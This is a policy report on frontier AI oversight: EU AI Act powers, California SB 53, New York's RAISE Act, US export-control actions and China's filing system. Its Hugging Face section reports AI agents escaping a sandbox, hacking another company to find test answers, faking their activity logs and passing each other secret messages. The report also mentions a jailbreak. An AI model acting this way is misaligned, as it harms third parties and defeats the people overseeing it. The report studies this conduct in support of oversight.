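Under the Act, the AI Office, acting for the Commission, can demand documents and information from the company. If the answers are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can run its own evaluation of the model and require access, including to the source code. It can then ask the company to reduce the risk, and the Commission can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Withholding information or access is enough to incur a fine. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

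A company can still release the model the day after notifying, and the Commission does not have to reach any decision. But the Commission does not lose its powers when a deadline passes, so the scheme resembles CFIUS's power over completed deals more than it resembles merger control. A recall works less well for AI than for most products, because if a company has published a model's weights, copies will remain in use whatever the Commission orders.

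The reporting duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties a year after they began, so for the first year the AI Office received notices but could not compel companies to do anything. The Commission has now had these powers for four months. The early steps of enforcement are hard to see from outside because the AI Office can send a company questions confidentially.

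The Act also generally excludes research and testing on a model before its release, even though the notice may arrive during that period. A company that uses a powerful model only in its own laboratories is therefore much harder for the AI Office to reach than one that sells access to it.

### Reports to California's emergency office

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) does deal with internal use. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers must publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, and that the law protects whistleblowers. Two other kinds of report go confidentially to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES),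 which coordinates the state's disaster response.

The first is a report of a "critical safety incident", due within 15 days of discovery. If the incident poses an imminent threat, the developer must tell law enforcement or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report includes the incident's date and nature, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

The second required report is a summary of any assessment the developer has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page where developers file, quotes the statute as requiring a summary every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. The Reason Foundation warns that these summaries could become a formality that companies submit even when nothing has changed. The flexible schedule should reduce that problem,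 but it also lets the developer decide how often it reports to the state.

Cal OES must review the incident reports, but the law does not specify what it should look for or how it should respond to an alarming report. The office can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It cannot require a developer to answer further questions, and it cannot stop a training run or a release. The legislature also exempted the reports from California's public records law. Cal OES will start publishing its own reports on these incidents in 2027, according to LAist, so the public does not yet have an official count.

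The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. A developer violates the law by failing to report, making false statements or not following its own published framework. Causing harm is not in itself a violation.

This last feature has already led to two disputes. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required, which OpenAI denied (Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026)). In September the group said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including some on loss of control over its models (Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026)). Both complaints came from outsiders comparing public documents. That is some evidence for the criticism in Americans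 for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### The case for collecting evidence first

SB 53 follows the approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the state's governor, which recommended that the state "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues defend the law in *Trust but Verify* (2026). They argue that legislators may entrench bad rules if they write detailed ones now, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. Disclosure gives them evidence for better rules later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

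Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the law only makes companies disclose their intentions. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and banned the deployment of some dangerous models, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Collecting evidence first is reasonable in a new field, but California does not receive the large volume of notices from which the European Commission learned to write its block exemptions. It can learn only from the incidents its law requires companies to report, and the legislature defined those incidents narrowly. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, describes how the final bill weakened incident reporting after the technology industry lobbied against it.

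### New York's shorter deadline

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended act closely follows California's law, including the summaries of internal-use risk, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident rather than California's 15 days. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. The office must assess the large developers and publish a report every year, but it has no power under the act to block a model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

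The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, and Congress has several bills before it.

### The Hugging Face attack

The first major test of these laws came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking real systems. It ran AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents found a flaw in the one service connecting it to the outside and worked their way to a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently because they expected to find the answers to their test there, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts.

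About 700 agents took part in an intrusion that lasted two and a half days. OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the attack. According to Hugging Face, the agents got into five customer datasets.

State officials said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. A spokesperson added that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Mission Local found that the law also did not cover the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed after the attack, or a previously undisclosed May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

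The state's reading is defensible but not obviously right. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour doesn't count.

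KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, but an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that the agents also faked parts of their activity logs and left each other secret messages. If nobody designed the test to bring out deception of OpenAI, the exclusion may not apply.

A reporting duty would then depend on whether the deception showed a higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Some experts would say that hundreds of agents cooperating to escape their developer's control easily meet that test, and others that agents looking for exam answers do not. The developer judges first, as EcoHealth did about its viruses, and has reasons to decide that it need not report. OpenAI's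 representative at the hearing, John Lindsay, said he could not yet classify the incident legally.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that the definitions left "gaping holes". She also said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, which is doubtful because the research group Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 3 took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying, which suggests that the legislature was learning little from the reports.

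State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is judging his own bill, but SB 1047 did count some autonomous behaviour as an incident if it raised the risk of a catastrophe, even when nobody was hurt. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

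The other laws did little to fill the gap. New York's was not yet in force. Europe's code of practice was a better fit because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI had signed it. But one of the models was an unreleased prototype, so the AI Act may not have applied to its testing. Incident reports to the AI Office are confidential, so the public may not learn whether OpenAI filed one. The Commission could not have enforced the duty until August, after the attack was over.

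OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face first described the break-in, so a 15-day deadline would not have made much difference in this case. It might have mattered more for the incidents where there was no outside victim to announce them.

### The attorney general's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena. He sued the company on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws on its first page, neither of which mentions AI: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's law on public nuisances. Bonta is using these laws to deal with a problem that, according to Cal OES, the state's AI law had not required OpenAI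 to report.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and, without proper oversight, tested models it knew were dangerous. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two sides may count incidents differently, but if the figures are roughly right, in about two months of investigation the state learned of many incidents that neither OpenAI's public statements nor the reporting law had revealed. Even so, Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages.

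OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

OpenAI is right that it was not alone. Earlier in November, four advocacy groups had prepared their own suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges, among other incidents, that agents entered an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private plaintiffs have a harder task under this law because, unlike the attorney general, they must show that they lost money or property.

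Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants each of the two OpenAI defendants to pay $2,500 for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000, but it could find far more violations by counting every misleading statement to a customer separately. The order would matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, since a judge could require changes to its testing that Cal OES has no power to demand.

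Under general laws, Bonta does not have to show that a model crossed a compute threshold or hurt anyone. But he has to prove his case before he gets a remedy, which may come years after the incident, when OpenAI will be testing very different models. A judge would also have to decide what safe testing requires without a technical standard from the legislature. A nuisance claim is especially uncertain because the state must show interference with a right the public shares, and the main victim in July was one company.

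### The schemes compared

The federal column combines the 2023 order with the rule Commerce proposed in 2024, neither of which is now in effect.

| | US federal, 2023–25 | European Union | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10²⁶ operations, or plans for it | Model crosses 10²⁵ operations, or will; serious incidents | Critical safety incidents; assessments of risk from internal use | Much the same as California |
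| Content | Training plans, security, ownership of weights, test results | Evidence about the threshold; under the code, safety framework, model report and incident reports | Date and nature of the incident; summary of the risk assessment | Much the same as California |
| Deadline | Quarterly, under the proposal | 2 weeks; 2 to 15 days for incidents under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent; summaries every 3 months or on the developer's schedule | 72 hours for incidents |
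| Recipient | Commerce Department | European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Waiting period | None | None | None | None |
| Information demand | Yes, under the Defense Production Act | Yes, including access to the model | None for the emergency office; the attorney general can issue subpoenas | The office assesses developers; the attorney general can investigate |
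| Stop power | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the market | None without a court order under another law | None for the office |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 and a year in prison for wilful refusal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

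## Can a notice become a permit without a new law?

No American law on AI lets an agency delay a model's release. In June 2026, however, federal officials forced one developer to restrict its newest models and persuaded another to limit a launch. They had announced a voluntary review system only that month. To restrict the first developer's models, they used export control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign adversaries.

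### Testing by agreement

The government was already getting release notices from some developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under voluntary agreements. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, and many other leading laboratories joined later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the first two agreements gave officials access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for public reporting of the results.

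The James Madison Institute thinks agreements like these could be enough. Laboratories would share any model with new abilities a few weeks before release, and officials would use the time to find threats and coordinate a response. This would need no new law and would not create a choke point that a later administration could exploit. But the proposal works only if the company agrees with the officials about what they find.

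Concern grew in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. By early May the White House was considering a formal government review of new models, while some officials wanted early access without the power to block a release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

### The order of 2 June

President Trump chose early access. His Executive Order 14409, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer could:

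- ask whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their defences early.

An earlier draft proposed up to 90 days. Even the shorter period can delay a launch by more than a month, because it comes before partners get early access rather than before the public release.

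The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks, sets the threshold for a covered model after consulting other officials. The threshold depends on classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not be enough for a model to meet it.

The order contains almost no response protocol and does not explain what officials should do if they find a serious danger, or what happens when the 30 days end. It states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to sue over a late review.

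Just Security, a legal website, pointed out that the president could not have lawfully created a permit system without a statute authorizing it. But the order left every agency's existing legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had launched Fable 5, a general-use model, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to probe the model's safeguards for thousands of hours. A source quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* said the government had tested Fable and approved its deployment.

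Then researchers at Amazon reported a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that officials had asked Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models and that it had not done so. On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter covering Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5.

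Such a letter tells one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce can send one without first writing a rule for the whole industry. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has regularly used these letters to control shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letters often precede public restrictions.

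Export law can also apply inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian colleague, the law may treat this as a "deemed export" to Canada. The letter applied this idea to the two models. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to them in any country.

Americans could legally keep using the models, but Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had about 90 minutes to comply. If it left the models on, it risked penalties each time a foreigner used them, so it switched them off for everyone.

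Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The official who spoke to Axios gave two reasons: the jailbreak had alarmed the administration, and the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government's national security systems were better protected. Anthropic could respond to the jailbreak by improving its safeguards, but it had little control over the security of the government's systems.

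Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and consisted mainly of asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. It argued that no developer could release a new frontier model if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

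Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. Still, a few minor results in one demonstration do not show what a skilled attacker could have achieved with the same technique. An independent test comparing the jailbroken model with rival models on harder targets would have been better evidence, and the government could have run one before sending its letter.

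Both sides agreed that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party two days before the letter. In its reply, Anthropic said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

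### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

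The second provision was an odd basis for the letter, because it concerns particular countries and the letter covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown, a law firm, found no precedent for using it this broadly, but accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

Lawyers also doubted whether using a model over the internet is an export. A user types a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought Commerce lacked the power to control it.

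The government's best argument is based on distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. If foreign companies can copy a model's abilities this way, access to its answers may be almost as valuable as access to the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument but finds that existing rules weigh against it. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

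Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more favourable, calling the legal authority plausible. He suggested that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop controlled items. That might justify restricting some answers, such as working code for an attack, but it is a weak basis for restricting an entire model that people also use for ordinary tasks such as drafting letters.

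Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada who had lost access to Fable, sued on 23 June to have the letter set aside. A week later Commerce withdrew the controls, so the courts may never decide whether it had the power to impose them.

The Defense Department's 1983 decision to classify a steel producer's metals affected one sale. Lutnick's letter used borrowed authority on a much larger scale, cutting off a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

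### How the models came back

Commerce relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). A second letter exempted the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, but Fable stayed offline.

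On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic announced that Fable would be available worldwide the next day. His letter listed three commitments by the company:

- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

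Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The company promised to give early access to future models, share information about jailbreaks rapidly, and provide computing power for joint research with the government.

Officials obtained several useful safety measures in less than three weeks. But Commerce reserved the right to bring back the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter did not define a breach or promise a hearing before new controls. Anthropic, which had accepted voluntary testing before June, now had to keep cooperating or risk losing its main products again.

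### GPT-5.6 waits for approval

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. He told employees that the company did not prefer limited releases at the government's request as a long-term arrangement. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

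No known law required OpenAI to wait those 12 days. It may have complied because it shared the government's concerns, but it had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. If a day's delay and a day's shutdown cost a company the same amount, waiting 12 days would be cheaper than risking an 18-day shutdown only if the company thought the chance of a shutdown was above two-thirds. But a shutdown costs more per day, because customers have already built products around the model. If it costs five times as much, the threshold falls to about 13%.

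These figures are illustrative and probably understate the incentive, because OpenAI could still serve some customers during its limited release, and a company cannot know in advance that a shutdown will last only 18 days. Officials do not need to use their power often for other companies to take it into account.

### The secret framework

The White House met its August deadline for the framework but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went over the final version with selected companies, which also included Meta and Nvidia.

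Public information about the framework comes mainly from unnamed people familiar with the discussions. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. Her source said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. Officials wanted companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions. A group of officials from different parts of the administration would review them.

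During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and even the company's own employees would have only limited access. This could reduce the risk from internal use. But a company that submits a model only when it is nearly finished may already have used it internally for months.

The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it explicitly does not restrict them after release. A recall cannot reach published copies, so a review before publication would matter more for an open model than for a closed one. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer closed models if they believe the government has approved them.

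Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government's first response was 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

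On 30 October the government withheld another 30 records in full but had to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list. One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28, dated from 25 June to 17 September, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government pointed to only one record, a draft executive order from May, as the legal authority for the framework.

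The framework was still unpublished at the start of December 2026. The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and reveal confidential customer lists. Those are good reasons to withhold the test questions and some of the names, but much weaker reasons to hide how long a review takes, who decides and how a company can challenge the decision.

In September the White House also obtained a public promise from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting the president. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. The companies agreed to be "morally" bound, so the government has no new legal remedy if one of them breaks the commitment.

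### Voluntary or de facto licensing?

The administration maintains that it has not created a licensing system. After the June order, the White House said in a statement reported by PBS, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models." The order supports this position, since it imposes no penalty on a company that declines to take part. The framework also leaves out open models and probably most companies whose models are less advanced.

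Critics say the order's wording matters less than what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export controls are an implicit threat to every frontier model developer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, also called the result a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's approach.

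The events of June and July largely support the critics. Anthropic declined a request to pause and received a binding order. OpenAI accepted a request to limit its release and waited for approval. The government's list of records shows that it was still clearing companies' early partners in mid-September. For the most capable closed models, this fits the usual meaning of de facto licensing, in which no law requires permission but companies do not proceed without it.

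The evidence for the period after September is weaker. Clearing a trusted partner differs from approving a public release, and because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has ever refused a review or released a model over the government's objections. If a company did either without consequences, the administration's description would be much more convincing.

Calling the system a licence may also overstate its benefits to companies. A licence normally gives its holder some protection, as CFIUS's safe harbor does for foreign buyers. Anthropic had reportedly received approval for Fable, yet lost the right to offer it to foreigners three days after the launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Companies therefore have a reason to cooperate, but no guarantee that they can keep selling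 the model if they do.

Anthropic's other disputes with the government make the lack of rules more worrying. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, after a disagreement over how the military could use its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this history makes it hard to tell whether officials acted for safety or to hurt a company they disliked. No public evidence settles the question. A published standard, applied to every developer, would have made the accusation of retaliation easier to disprove.

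The critics want different remedies. The Center for American Progress would let the government temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and judicial review. The FRONTIER Act, co-sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, would give oversight to a civilian agency. Opponents of licensing would prefer that the government have no power to block releases because they fear political misuse, and they can cite the events of June as a strong example. But those events also show that an administration can block a model without an AI licensing law. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that officials use blunt measures because they lack a standard process and proportionate remedies.

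Any new law would also raise a constitutional question. If the courts treat an AI model or its answers as protected speech, a licensing system would probably need clear standards, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. A secret framework with an undefined threshold would have trouble meeting those requirements if a court treated it as a licence.

### China's filing system

China has a compulsory system that its regulator calls "filing" rather than licensing. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to assess the security of its service and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots open to the Chinese public. The measures exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering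 it to the public in China.

The underlying rules, which the CAC and other agencies wrote for recommendation algorithms, describe an ordinary notice. A company files within ten working days after its service starts. The regulator must issue a filing number within 30 working days if the documents are complete, and must explain why it has not issued one if they are incomplete.

Chinese officials require companies to apply before launching a generative AI service, rather than afterwards. A company applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and provides its security assessment and access to the model for testing. The provincial office reviews the material and passes it to the national regulator. Companies often wait months for a filing number. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August,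 when officials cleared the first group of companies.

A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks that companies must test for, from undermining "core socialist values" to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

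By the end of 2024, the CAC had announced 302 completed filings, 238 of them from that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025 and has continued to grow. In 2024, local offices also used a simpler procedure to register 105 applications built on models already on file. The CAC does not publish the number of companies that failed or gave up, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it rejects filings.

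Scholars disagree about whether this filing requirement is a licence. If it is, the CAC may have exceeded its powers, because China's Administrative Licensing Law generally does not let a ministry create a new licence through its own rules, and the Interim Measures are rules of that kind. Those who accept the official term "filing" argue that it is a way for the state to collect information, and that the measures do not expressly require a filing number before launch. Others call it a licence in disguise, because officials test the model, can withhold the number and expect the company to wait for it.

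The second view describes the practice better. A company that must pass a test and wait for an official's answer is in much the same position as an applicant for a licence, whatever the form is called. But the official term affects the company's rights, because the licensing law contains rules on deadlines and written reasons for a refusal, and the CAC can avoid them by treating the procedure as a filing.

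### Two ways to make companies wait

| | United States, 2026 | China |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A voluntary review under an executive order, with export controls used against one company | Compulsory filing under a regulator's rules |
| Speed | Up to 30 days for a review; the export letter took effect within hours | 30 working days under the rules, often months in practice |
| Predictability | Classified threshold and unpublished framework | Published test criteria, applied by officials with wide discretion |
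| Reasons | The export letter gave no details of the security concern | Required when documents are incomplete; otherwise often informal |
| Appeal | None provided in the export letters; companies can sue | Administrative review or a lawsuit, at least in principle |

The American approach is faster for a company that the government trusts. GPT-5.6 went from a limited launch to general approval in 12 days, far less than many Chinese companies wait for a filing number. The American approach also let officials act within hours when they saw a possible emergency, but that speed meant they took a model off the market before anyone had publicly tested the evidence against it.

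Chinese companies can prepare more easily, because they know which questions to test and what score they need. But much of the Chinese standard concerns political censorship, and a model could pass while being very useful to hackers. The American threshold targets a dangerous ability more directly, although a company without access to the classified tests may not know whether its next model will meet it.

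American companies are clearly better placed to challenge a decision because they can take the government to an independent court, while a Chinese company would have to sue a regulator that also controls its other online services. Yet Anthropic did not publicly contest the June letter in court. It negotiated and had its models back well before a lawsuit was likely to finish. When a newer product may replace the current one within months, the right to sue helps little unless a judge can hear the case within days.

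## What can a notice filed before training tell a regulator?

Under the US framework, officials reportedly want to see models that are nearly ready for release, which leaves them a few weeks to find problems. A notice filed before training would give them months to prepare, but they would have no model to examine, and the developer could only forecast what the model would be able to do. Officials who review mergers and new chemicals have more evidence. When two companies report a merger, staff can study their current prices and customers. A new chemical has a known structure, so EPA can compare it with similar chemicals or order a test.

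### What the developer knows, and when

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training. They also promised to share details they could not publish with bodies such as their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a developer could disclose before a large run:

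- when training should start and end, and how many operations it should take;
- where the computing clusters are, who owns them, how large they are and what powers them;
- what the training data contains, such as biological sequences, and how the developer guards against tampering;
- how it protects the cluster and the model's weights from theft and sabotage;
- what abilities it expects, and whether they will come close to any of its risk thresholds;
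- how it will monitor the model during training, so that it continues only if the risks stay acceptable;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

The expected abilities are a forecast, but most of the other items are facts or plans, so an agency can check later whether the developer kept to them. The dates alone are useful because they let government testers reserve time and cybersecurity agencies help protect the cluster.

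During training, the developer learns whether the model is improving as expected and can test unfinished versions. Tests of the finished model reveal more, because some behaviour appears only when staff give the model real tools and long tasks, or run many copies together, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), warned that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Even a finished model can be hard to assess, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

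### How well can developers forecast abilities?

Forecasts usually start from a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. At each position in the text, the developer records the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would have a loss of about 0.92, and one that always gave it a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69.

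Loss tends to fall predictably as developers use more computation in training, and abilities sometimes improve predictably too. Before finishing GPT-4, OpenAI used models trained with a thousand times less computation to forecast its average success on a set of programming problems, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). But performance on individual problems could depart from the trend.

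*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On others, performance got worse as loss improved, jumped suddenly or showed no clear trend. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which training data looked better. The 39% figure may not carry over to frontier models, because it comes from one set of research models and the usual benchmarks of the time.

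Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, got more encouraging results on an easier problem. Using about 7,000 models, they estimated a ceiling for each amount of computation, a score that only 2% of models should exceed. They fitted the ceilings to older models and checked them against newer ones. On four of six tests, the share of newer models under the ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, however, newer models kept exceeding the ceiling. The study also compared old and new models only where their amounts of computation overlapped, but a training notice for a record-sized run needs a forecast beyond that range.

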